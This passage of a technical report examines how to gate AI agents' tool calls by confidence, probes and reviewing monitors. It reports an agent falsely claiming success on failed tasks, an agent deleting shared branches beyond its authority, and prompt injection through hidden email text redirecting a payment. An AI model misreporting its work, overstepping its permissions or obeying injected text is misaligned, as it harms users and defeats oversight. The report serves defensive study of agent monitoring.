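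Small choices in how the gate collects these signals, such as the default for a missing number, can change which calls it runs. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has the agent write its action on one line and, on the next, a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole task will succeed. If the number is missing or malformed, the software substitutes 0.5. On recorded shopping tasks, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model wrote a readable number only 8% of the time, so the default would have supplied most of the scores. A score of 0.5 escalates a call at the refund gate, where the threshold is 0.98, but lets a call run at a gate for harmless lookups with a threshold of 0.1.

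The result of a self-check can also depend on how its probability is read. Zhao and colleagues tried two methods. In one, the scorer wrote its verdict freely and they read the probability of the token it wrote. In the other, they forced both YES and NO and compared their probabilities. The two methods mostly agreed, but on one set of single function calls, the free version had an AUROC of 0.72 while the forced version was close to chance.

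### The same model, read in two ways

Most comparisons between stated confidence and other signals change several things at once. For example, a large open-weight model's judgments of a commercial agent's code were far more accurate than the agent's own stated confidence, but that could be because the judging model was more capable.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a comparison that rules out this explanation. They had one model, Qwen3-32B, first state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each proposed action, and then they read the log-probability of its verdict on the same action. On five of six datasets, the log-probability had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the stated confidence. On the sixth, the missing-arguments set where the verdict fails, the difference was only 0.02.

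The model and the information in the prompt were the same both times, so neither greater ability nor extra context can explain the gain. The model had information about which calls were wrong that the number it wrote didn't capture. According to the paper, writing a number compresses the model's uncertainty into a few tokens, which loses information at any model size. Because Qwen3-32B was judging another agent's calls, the experiment tests stated numbers as a way of getting information about a model's uncertainty and doesn't measure how well agents detect their own mistakes.

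Part of the gain could come from ties, which count half in the AUROC. Suppose each right call is paired with each wrong one, and both calls have the same stated number in 40% of the pairs. If a finer score puts 70% of those tied pairs in the right order and leaves the other pairs unchanged, the AUROC rises by 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.08. The form of the question may also matter, since one score comes from a percentage and the other from a yes/no verdict. Averaging all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, would help to separate the two effects.

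### Few numbers, few thresholds

Ties in stated confidence are very common. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined six models that stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values covered between 78% and 92% of its answers. The values still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but only coarsely.

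In a hypothetical example, the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds. It states a confidence of 100 for 150 of them, 95 for 600 and something lower for the rest. Of the refunds at 100, 99% are correct, and of those at 95, 94% are. The gate can run 150 refunds at 99% accuracy or 750 at 95%. If the shop wants 97% accuracy, it has to choose the first option, which covers only 15% of the refunds. It could run about 100 more by picking at random among the refunds at 95, but then which customers wait for a person would depend on chance.

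*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) defines a score's granularity as the number of distinct levels at which a gate could accept an answer, and treats it separately from how well the score ranks answers. Platt scaling doesn't increase granularity, because tied scores stay tied. The paper also compares single confidence statements with scores built from ten answers, either to paraphrases of the question or to smaller sub-questions. Combining ten numbers gives more possible values, but takes ten model calls.

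Changing the scale can make confidence scores cluster more. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B, given a scale from 0 to 9, used seven distinct values and mostly wrote 8 or 9. Clustering also affects agents that use confidence to decide whether they need a tool. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that three different cutoffs on stated confidence gave the same result, 89.5% accuracy. The next cutoff lowered accuracy to 82.4%, and no cutoff gave a result in between.

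### Overconfidence on finished work

Ties are a bigger problem because the highest confidence scores are unreliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. After an agent wrote a patch, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the patch was correct. It could inspect the patch and the code but could not run anything. Judging a whole task this way is harder than checking one call. The last column gives the result when the second agent was prompted to look for bugs before estimating.

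| Model | Patches that worked | Average stated chance | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models have newer successors, which may do better. The overconfidence is large enough to be convincing with 100 tasks, but the differences between the prompts are not statistically significant. Rescaling could correct an average confidence that is 38 points too high, but it could not improve the near-chance AUROCs of ordinary review.

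The bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence in different ways across models. GPT-5.2-Codex's stated confidence fell by about as much on good patches (0.11) as on bad ones (0.12). This lowered its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 but didn't improve how well its confidence ranked good patches above bad ones. Platt scaling of the original numbers lowered the error to 0.01 without the extra review. The other two models' confidence fell more on bad patches than on good ones, which suggests that the review found real bugs, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. The review also raised the cost per task from 23 to 52 cents.

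Across the three models, ordinary review gave 72% of the failed patches a stated chance of success of at least 70%, so a gate with a 70% threshold would accept them. With the bug-finding prompt, the gate would still accept 45% of the failed patches.

### Does the type of tool matter?

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that search tools raised a model's stated confidence in its wrong answers, while code interpreters lowered it. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, in three setups: without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after it was trained with rewards (reinforcement learning) to use the tool well. For a fair comparison, they averaged its stated confidence only over questions it got wrong in all three setups.

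| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code interpreter | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code interpreter | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The proposed explanation is that code and search tools give different feedback when something goes wrong. Faulty code often stops with an error message, while a search nearly always returns some text, whether or not it answers the question. The model then treats having looked something up as evidence that its answer is right.

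This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics, so the subject changed along with the tool. The model was also bad at using the interpreter when merely prompted to, with its accuracy on MATH-500 falling from 63% to 49%, so its lower confidence may partly reflect failed attempts. A cleaner test would give the model both tools for the same questions. Even the lowest figure in the table is an average confidence of 87% in answers that were all wrong.

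The classification is also hard to apply to a shop's tools. Xuan and colleagues group API queries with search and SQL queries with code interpreters, so the same order lookup could be in either group depending on how a developer wrote it. If their explanation is right, the important difference is whether a mistake produces a visible error. A lookup with a mistyped order number may return another customer's order in the normal format, giving the agent no reason to lower its confidence.

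### When the agent reports that it is done

Many systems close a task when the agent reports success, even though nobody decided to use that report as a signal. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) checked these completion claims on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The system used the model qwen3.7-plus to check whether a task was feasible, plan it and carry it out. It fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71.

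The agent claimed success in 64 of the 71 failed tasks. It ran out of steps in six, and a content filter stopped one. It declared failure in none of them, although it could have done so at any point in roughly 9,100 model calls. In 61 of the 64 false claims, the agent mentioned no obstacle. The benchmark gives partial credit, so some failures could be near misses, but the average scores imply that the failed tasks earned only about 13% of the available credit.

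The agent's claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time, barely above its overall success rate of 80.3%, so an operator could learn almost nothing from them that she couldn't learn from the agent's track record. Claims from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker 7-billion-parameter agent, were somewhat more informative. It solved 32.1% of the tasks, and its claims of success were correct 44.9% of the time.

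Kumar and colleagues found a gap between the agent's working notes and its final report. During one failed run, the agent wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported the task as done. An external monitor may be able to use such notes, but a gate that triggers only when the agent declares failure would have missed all 71 failures. They found no evidence of strategic deception, and they didn't test agents that had a reason to evade monitoring.

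### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can train a model to state better numbers. A common method rewards the model according to the Brier score. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is

1 − (c − Y)².

An agent gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of success, whatever that chance is. Suppose it is 80%. Stating 0.8 gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84, while stating 1.0 scores 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.80.

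This reward can lower accuracy when it is combined with the reward for getting the task right. One version, which Xuan and colleagues tested on search agents, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts (c − Y)². With a stated confidence of zero, correct and wrong answers both get zero, so a model that reports no confidence gains nothing by being right. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward became very good at flagging its wrong answers, partly because it gave more of them. On Natural Questions, its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.09 and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.94, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%.

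Their remedy is a reward of at least 1 for every correct answer and at most 0 for every wrong one, with the confidence term adjusting the amount within each range. With this reward, accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%, and the AUROC was 0.70. The calibration error fell only to 0.30, so the agent remained badly calibrated. In the other models they trained, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, stated confidence also separated correct from wrong answers better on all three sets of questions, with little or no loss of accuracy.

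Hathidara trained an agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether it would succeed at a whole task in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent succeeded in about 20% of games. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement could have come from stating lower confidence at every step, because failed games last longer and only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful games. An agent that always stated 0.057 would have had almost no calibration error. The trained agent's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

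The ranking results are better evidence of learning. After training, the AUROC for the first three steps of a game rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Training only on the output format did not produce these gains, and the agent's success rate hardly changed.

The agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail. In one test before training, in which it always chose its most probable output, it stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first stated confidence distinguished easier tasks from harder ones. The agent got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, except in a second game, TextWorld, where there was some improvement early in each attempt. This kind of confidence might help the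 shop send difficult requests to a person at the start of a conversation, but it would be less useful for catching one wrong refund among many similar ones.

Calibration training may not carry over to harder or unfamiliar work either. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with a Brier-type reward for stated confidence. Its calibration error was 0.07 on MATH-500, 0.32 on the much harder AIME 2025, and 0.56 on graduate-level science questions, where it answered 38% correctly. All of this error was overconfidence. The tests used questions rather than tool calls, but an agent that meets a new kind of request is in a similar position.

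Training models to state calibrated numbers does not remove the ties either. On mathematics problems, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) counted 15 and 22 usable thresholds for two such methods, compared with 372 for a continuous score read from the model. On coding problems, a model trained with one of these methods stated its highest value for half of all answers, so no threshold would let a gate run only the safest quarter.

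### Where stated confidence works

On some tasks, some agents assess themselves about as well as a separate judge model does, so adding a judge increases cost and provides very little extra information. Zhao and colleagues report that one commercial agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 on app-control programs, compared with 0.92 and 0.88 for the verdicts of two judge models. On database queries, another agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.73 for a large judge model.

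An agent's stated confidence can be informative on one task and useless on another. For two open-weight agents in the study, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 on Berkeley tasks, but only 0.51 to 0.53 on a set of single function calls. The signal can also be weaker than it appears over long runs. Lin and colleagues found that it did not consistently beat a score based only on the step number.

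Stated confidence can also come with a reason, unlike a log-probability or the output of a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations). In one of the programming tasks of Kaddour and colleagues, the ordinary reviewer gave a patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% and explained that the code building the response would still omit the new field. The patch failed. A support worker who receives a refund marked "25%, the second charge may be an authorisation" knows what to check, even if the 25% is poorly calibrated.

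An operator can use a small sample of calls to check whether her agent's stated confidence helps separate right calls from wrong ones. With 50 of each, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.75 from 0.5, which is chance.

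## Measures taken from the model's internal states

Before a model outputs a log-probability or a stated confidence, it computes many intermediate numbers. Anyone who runs the model can record these numbers and look for signs of a mistake.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's activations, and the list for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the hidden state after the last layer, so they may not reflect much of what earlier layers computed. A model could carry information about a customer's other recent order through its middle layers and still give "4471" a probability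 of 0.99.

### Building a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for its refund gate, the shop would:

1. Collect calls that the agent has proposed, with the conversation that led to each.
2. Label each call right or wrong, by comparing it with a reference call or asking a person.
3. Run each conversation and call through the model and save the hidden state at a chosen token, such as the closing bracket of the call.
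4. Fit a classifier to the saved hidden states and their labels.
5. Apply the classifier to each new call after the agent writes it and before the software runs it.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number z in the hidden state by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ w·z + b)))

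Such a probe has 4,096 weights, so it can fit a few hundred labelled training calls perfectly by chance. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on calls that were not used in training.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, used this method with 18 open-weight models and 750 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. They read the internal states at the last token of each call at every fifth layer, trained probes on 70% of the calls and tested them on the rest. Among models that got more than about 80% of the calls right, most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with around 8 billion, and the best layers were in the middle or later part of the model.

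A threshold strict enough to catch 90% of the wrong calls also held back about 34% of the right ones for the larger models, and 50% to 60% for the smaller ones. The larger models got about 89% of their calls right, so out of 1,000 calls, the gate would stop 99 of the 110 wrong ones and about 300 right ones. The error rate among executed calls would fall from 11% to just under 2%, but only 60% of calls would pass the gate, and three-quarters of those sent to a reviewer would be right. These rates are rough because each model's test set had only about 25 wrong calls.

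Only someone who runs the model can read its internal states. If the agent is a commercial model behind an API, the provider could build a probe but the shop could not. Even with open weights, the serving software may not expose every layer. vLLM, a popular program for running models quickly, returned only the last layer's hidden states when Yeats and colleagues did their work, so they passed every finished call through a second, slower copy of the model to read the other layers. This extra pass generates no new text and is fairly quick, but it would delay a refund. A probe also works for only one model, so the shop would need to train a new one whenever it changed the agent's model.

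### MICE: how a call takes shape across the layers

The paper by Subramani and colleagues that introduced the general threshold formula also presents MICE ("model-internal confidence estimators"). MICE measures how early the model's tool call becomes fixed, rather than feeding a raw hidden state to a classifier.

The agent writes the call as usual. MICE then takes the hidden states from each earlier layer and converts them into their most likely tokens, a step normally applied only after the last layer. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives one draft of the call per layer, or 31 drafts for Llama3-8B. The drafts from roughly the first two-thirds of the layers look like random strings, and later ones get progressively closer to the final call. A separate language model scores how similar each draft is to the final call. A classifier then uses these 31 similarity scores and the summed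 token score (leaving out formatting tokens) to predict whether the call is right.

The idea is that a tool call deserves more trust if it formed gradually over the second half of the model's layers than if it changed abruptly in the last few, even if the final token probabilities are the same.

Subramani and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,500 calls, 30 for each of 50 functions, and tested it on 750 more. They wanted a measure that rewards a gate for good decisions, which calibration error does not, so they defined expected tool-calling utility. A right call that runs earns 1, a call that the gate holds back earns 0, and a wrong call that runs costs k. The utility is the average over all proposed calls, and the gate uses the threshold that suits the cost, k/(1 + k). Since the share of calls that are both right and executed is coverage minus the wrong-execution rate, this simplifies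 to

utility = coverage − (wrong-execution rate) / (1 − threshold)

Suppose a correct call adds 1 to utility, a wrong call subtracts 9, and a call that isn't run adds 0, so the threshold is 0.9. A gate that runs 40 calls out of 100, two of them wrong, has a utility of 0.40 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.20 per call. If four of the 40 are wrong, its utility is zero, the same as running no calls. A gate has positive utility only when the error rate among the calls it runs is below 1 − threshold.

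The table compares the random-forest version of MICE, which averages the output of 1,000 decision trees, with token confidence after Platt scaling. Every function called in the test data also appears in the training data.

| Agent | Wrong call costs 1: rescaled confidence | MICE | Wrong call costs 9: rescaled confidence | MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.035 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
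| Llama3.2-3B | 0.000 | 0.071 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

MICE did better throughout. Its advantage over two other ways of rescaling the same confidence was statistically significant for all three agents at the lower penalty for a wrong call, and for the two larger agents at the higher one. MICE made no significant difference when the penalty was only 1/9, because running nearly every call was already close to the best policy. Token confidence without rescaling was dangerous at a penalty of 9, where its utility ranged from −0.32 to −1.53.

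The absolute numbers are small, though. Judging by the utility of running every call, these agents were right only about 31% to 42% of the time, and a perfect gate would have a utility equal to that accuracy. At the higher penalty for wrong calls, MICE achieved about a twentieth of that maximum. Gating with MICE identified a few calls that were safe enough to run, while gating with rescaled confidence identified almost none.

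Most of the information still came from token confidence. It was about three times as important to the random forest as the other inputs, and a logistic regression on confidence alone did nearly as well as one that also used the layer similarities. The method needs fairly few labels. On Llama3-8B, the random forest with 300 labelled calls beat a rescaling method with all 1,500. But on functions missing from its training data, MICE was no better than rescaled confidence.

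### Detecting the wrong tool

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, built a probe that needs no second pass because it reads only the last layer while the agent writes the call. They gave three open-weight models calculator-like tasks, such as computing loan payments and body-mass index, and labelled a call wrong if its function or arguments differed from a reference. A small neural network classified each call from three last-layer vectors joined together: the hidden state at the start of the function name, the average hidden state over all argument tokens, and the hidden state at the closing bracket.

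The baselines compared the model's calls across three runs of the same request to check whether they agreed. In the table, accuracy is the share of calls that a detector classifies correctly as right or wrong. A detector that approves every call therefore has an accuracy equal to the share of calls that are right.

| Model | Right calls | Probe: accuracy | Probe: wrong calls caught | Resampling: accuracy | Resampling: wrong calls caught |
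|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 86% | 53% | 95% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 73% | 61% | 94% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 83% | 74% | 62% | 94% | 45% |

Healy and colleagues' probe was less accurate than resampling for every model, and for Qwen-7B it was less accurate than approving every call. For GPT-OSS-20B, its recall on wrong calls, which a gate has to catch, was 0.53. Healy and colleagues claim higher recall than the baselines and cite 0.86 for this model, but that figure averages over right and wrong calls. The probe caught more errors than resampling only for Qwen-7B, where two out of three calls it flagged were correct.

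Used as a gate, the GPT-OSS-20B probe would allow about 85% of calls and lower the error rate among executed calls from 24% to 13%. It takes almost no computing time, while resampling takes several times as much. However, the probe's figures may include calls it was trained on, because the detailed results for two of the models cover all 2,411 calls rather than only the 20% set aside for testing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe and the baselines may also have been tested on different calls, since the baselines' accuracy and recall imply that 24% of calls were wrong, compared with 43% in the probe's results.

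Resampling did far better here than on the commercial agents Zhao and colleagues tested, perhaps because the outputs of these open models vary more from sample to sample.

The choice of layer may have limited the probe's performance. Yeats and colleagues note that the last layer is often not the best one. The method of combining the hidden states seems to matter much less. Healy and colleagues tried ten methods on one model, and the AUROC stayed between 0.716 and 0.721.

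### A probe for whether a tool is needed

Some of the most impressive probe results are for a different question, whether a model can solve a task without a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, the study behind the When2Tool benchmark, trained a probe to predict this. Each model attempted 900 training tasks unaided, and the tasks it failed were labelled "tool needed". The probe reads the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models.

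The software then writes the first sentence of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Depending on the probe's score, that sentence is either a statement that the model can manage alone or a statement that it needs a tool. To compare signals fairly, the researchers let two others choose the sentence in the same way. One was a self-check, in which the model is asked whether it can manage without tools and the software reads the probability of "No". The other was first-token likelihood, the probability that the model's reply opens with a tool call. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 2,250 test tasks, at the settings where all three used about 0.76 calls per task:

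| Signal | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Probe | 90.4% |
| Self-check | 87.1% |
| First-token likelihood | 85.6% |

With no intervention, the model solved 89.2% of the tasks and made 0.94 calls per task, so the probe saved about a fifth of the calls without reducing accuracy. It worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B, where a mid-range threshold cut calls by about a third but accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7%.

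The 90.4% is the share of tasks the agent solved, not the share of calls the probe judged correctly. The probe reads the hidden states before the agent writes a call, so it can't judge the call. It would be nearly useless as a gate in the refund shop. The agent can't move money without the refund function, so every refund request needs a tool, whether or not the shop owes the customer money and whether the agent then writes 4471 or 4417.

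### Uncertainty, readiness to act, or wording

A probe with a high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain information that correlates with the label. This information could be about the model's uncertainty, its readiness to act, or just the wording of the request.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied readiness to act. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differ in a single verb. Qwen3-8B opened a tool call when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. For each of 300 pairs, they took the hidden state after layer 24 at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the "discuss" state from the "write" state. They then averaged the differences to get the tool-call vector.

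On 200 new pairs, adding the vector to the hidden state made the model open a tool call on every "discuss" request, and subtracting it prevented a call on every "write" request. The same vector also worked outside coding, in long customer-service conversations with at least 16 tools. Adding it there produced a call on 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it stopped 37% of the calls the model would have made. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a probe's AUROC because they show that the model's decision depends on this direction.

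The vector encodes more than the verb, since subtracting it also stopped 93% of calls on requests that contain no instruction, such as questions of the form "Is it true that ...?". *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports a related result on which tool a model picks. The study kept each request fixed and deleted the tool that the request called for. The hidden state after the deletion predicted the model's replacement choice better than the state before it, so the state depends on the list of tools as well as on the request.

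But the vector isn't a measure of uncertainty either. Much of the readiness to act came from the part of the prompt that shows the model how to format a call. The model almost never opened a call without this template, but almost always did when given the template without role instructions or tool descriptions, even if the request was only to discuss something. The template has no bearing on whether a call is correct, for example whether a customer is owed a refund. Gong and colleagues state that they did not test whether the calls were correct.

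A model's readiness to call a tool also differs from its need for one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a tool as necessary if a model failed at least once in ten unaided attempts. They trained one probe to predict necessity and another to predict whether the model would make a call. In the late layers, at the last token of the prompt, the two probes' weights pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so a change that raises one score hardly moves the other. Depending on the model, 27% to 54% of decisions to use or not use a calculator on arithmetic problems didn't match the need for it. Qwen3-8B's mismatches were mostly unnecessary calls, while Llama-3.2-3B's were mostly failures to make necessary ones.

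A gate could fail if its probe, trained on right and wrong calls, detects the agent's readiness to act instead of error. This could happen if many of the wrong calls in the training data were ones the agent should not have made and was hesitant to make. The probe would then do well in testing but miss errors the agent makes without hesitation, such as sending a refund to the wrong order. This can't explain much in the data of Yeats and colleagues, where unnecessary calls made up less than 2% of the calls for nearly every model, but other shortcuts are harder to rule out.

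### Does a probe detect errors or things that go along with them?

The 750 requests in that study were 600 for Python functions and 150 for Java or JavaScript. Qwen3-8B got 4% of the Python calls wrong and 39% of the others. A probe that detected only whether a request was for Python, and nothing about whether the call was right, would therefore have an AUROC of 0.78. For one of the 70-billion-parameter models, such a probe would score 0.79. Most of the actual probes scored above 0.80, but because the study pooled the languages, we can't tell how much of that came from recognising the language.

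Another of their comparisons has a similar problem. Probes worked far better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (AUROC 0.90 to 0.95) than on a version of the same base model that other developers had trained for tool use (0.72 to 0.83). But nearly 80% of the first model's errors were arguments of the wrong data type, compared with about 30% of the second's. Type errors may be easier to detect from hidden states, and ordinary code can catch them without a probe.

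Yeats and colleagues tested whether their probes had learned only specific mistakes by training them on some kinds of error (wrong values, missing arguments and broken syntax) and testing them on others (needless calls, invented names and wrong data types). Many probes still had an AUROC above 0.75, and they interpret this as a sign of a general representation of correctness. The result is evidence against the idea that a probe memorises one type of error, but the probes could still be relying on the language of the request. That shortcut would carry over from one kind of error to another if Java requests produce more of both.

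The When2Tool study acknowledges the same weakness. Its hard tasks involve trillion-scale arithmetic or invented events, so a probe could do well by recognising what a hard task looks like. A second probe, trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, solved 82.2% of tasks with 0.47 calls each, compared with 84.8% and 0.46 for the original. The original probe therefore has some information beyond difficulty, but the gap is small, and the second probe had a third fewer training examples.

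A shortcut has some use to an operator. If Java calls fail more often, it makes sense to send more of them to a person. But the shop could do that with a one-line rule, and the shortcut doesn't help it choose between two refunds.

An easy first check is to train a classifier on the text alone and compare it with one that uses the hidden states. In the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, described earlier, the text alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 and the internal state gave 0.88, so most of the ranking ability was available without access to the model. Few of the probe studies on tool calls make this comparison.

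A better test would compare calls made for the same request. The shop could sample the agent several times on each request, keep the requests that produced both right and wrong calls, and count how often the probe scores a right call above a wrong one. Language, topic and difficulty are the same within each pair, so the probe can't use them to tell the calls apart. Such pairs may be rare for strong agents, though, because their samples barely vary.

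The shop could also hold the call fixed and change the facts. It would take a conversation in which the order record shows two completed charges, edit the record so that the second is a card authorisation, and feed the model the same refund call after each version. The call is wrong only after the edited version. If the probe's score doesn't change between versions across many such pairs, the probe is not detecting this kind of error, whatever its AUROC on the full set of calls.

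## Why confidence in a call does not make it permissible

Even if the shop had a perfect probe, one that scored every correct call above every wrong one, it couldn't let the agent act on the score alone. A call can have the right function and arguments for an action the agent isn't permitted to take.

Whether a call should run depends on four properties. A call is correct if it has the function and arguments the task requires, and an uncertainty score is meant to estimate this property. A call is intended if the user wants it, authorised if the people responsible for the system allow the agent to make it for this user, and harmless if it does no damage that anyone would have to repair.

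A call can have some of these properties without the rest. If a customer wants a refund forty days after a purchase and the shop allows refunds only within thirty, the refund is intended but not authorised. Harm and intention can also occur without each other. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a review of flagged sessions from the company's coding agent. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for harm and, on a separate scale, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

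### Four calls

The first example is the refund from the start of this report. The agent scores it at 0.99, but the second "charge" is a card authorisation that will expire on its own.

In the second example, a customer asks about returns, and the shop's website has two public pages on the subject. The agent isn't sure which one to open, so its call to read one scores only 0.55.

The third is a real type of incident, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts from an internal log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The command was well formed, but the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

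The fourth case comes from *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). A user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and the agent reads the amount from an email. Hidden text in the email redirects the payment to a new account.

The scores in the table are invented for illustration.

| Call | Score | Correct | Intended | Authorised | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of a card authorisation | 0.99 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
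| Reading one of two public pages | 0.55 | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting shared branches | 0.99 | Yes, for the task as the agent read it | Perhaps not | No | No |
| Payment to the account in the hidden text | 0.99 | No | No | The function, but not the account | No |

### The argument from low uncertainty

Spelled out, the argument for running a confident call goes like this:

1. The call has a high score, so it is probably correct given what the agent has read.
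2. A call that is correct given what the agent has read is what the user intends.
3. If the user intends a call, the agent is authorised to make it.
4. An authorised call does too little harm to be worth checking.

So the gate should run the call.

In the refund case, the call was wrong despite its high score. Even with perfect calibration, one in a hundred calls scored 0.99 will be wrong. This is the only one of the four cases that a better correctness score could fix.

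In the invoice case, we can't assume the user intends whatever follows from what the agent read, because an attacker wrote part of it. The deletion shows that intention doesn't always bring authority. The user wanted a tidier project, but that didn't give the agent permission to destroy shared work.

The premise about harm fails when a user asks for a destructive command that she is authorized to run. Anthropic's coding agent has a category of "hard denies" for such cases. In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and it is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. She has to switch modes or run the command herself.

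The public page has a low score, so it is consistent with these premises. But a gate with a single threshold also assumes the converse, that a call with a low score needs a check, and the public page is a counterexample. Opening the wrong page wastes about a second, far less time than a support worker would spend checking the call.

A defender of the argument can answer some of this with the earlier rule that sets a low threshold for the page and a high one for the payment. The defender could also redefine the probability as the chance that a call is correct, intended and authorised. That would make the argument much stronger, but the signals in the previous sections don't estimate that probability. Ye and colleagues, for example, count a call as correct if it matches a reference call, which doesn't show whether anyone authorised it.

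A probability is often the wrong tool for deciding whether a call is authorised. If a shop lets its agent refund up to 500 dollars, a 600 dollar refund is over the limit however confident the model is in the call. Ordinary code can compare the refund with the limit and get an exact answer.

### Why a misled agent can be confident

Suppose the visible part of an invoice gives an account ending in 2210, but hidden text says the supplier has moved to one ending in 7731. A token's log-probability depends on all the text before it, including the hidden text. If the model follows the hidden text, it may therefore give each digit of 7731 a probability close to 1.

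The other signals have the same weakness. Ten samples from the agent will probably agree because each is generated with the same invoice in context. The hidden text is also in context when the agent states its confidence and when a surrogate scorer reads the whole conversation. All of these signals measure how well the call fits a conversation that the attacker partly wrote.

The agent may not be highly confident in such a case. A model that partly resists the hidden instruction may split its probability between the two accounts, which would produce a low score at the gate. This argument is based on how the signals work, and comparing an agent's scores on redirected and ordinary payments would test it directly.

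One remedy is to judge the call without the text that may have corrupted it. The model that reviews actions for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results that tools return. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reads a file containing an instruction to send a file of passwords to a web address, and follows it. That instruction is missing from the reviewing model's input, but the user's messages show that the user didn't ask for anything of the kind. However, this input doesn't always show where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewing model can't distinguish a name the agent found in a search result from one it made up.

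### Tracing where a value came from

Rahman and colleagues score exactly this, separately for each argument of a call:

influence = similarity(value, untrusted text) − similarity(value, user's request)

The influence score is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the gate allows a value if its score is at or below a threshold. A high influence score therefore counts against the value, whereas a high confidence score lets a call run.

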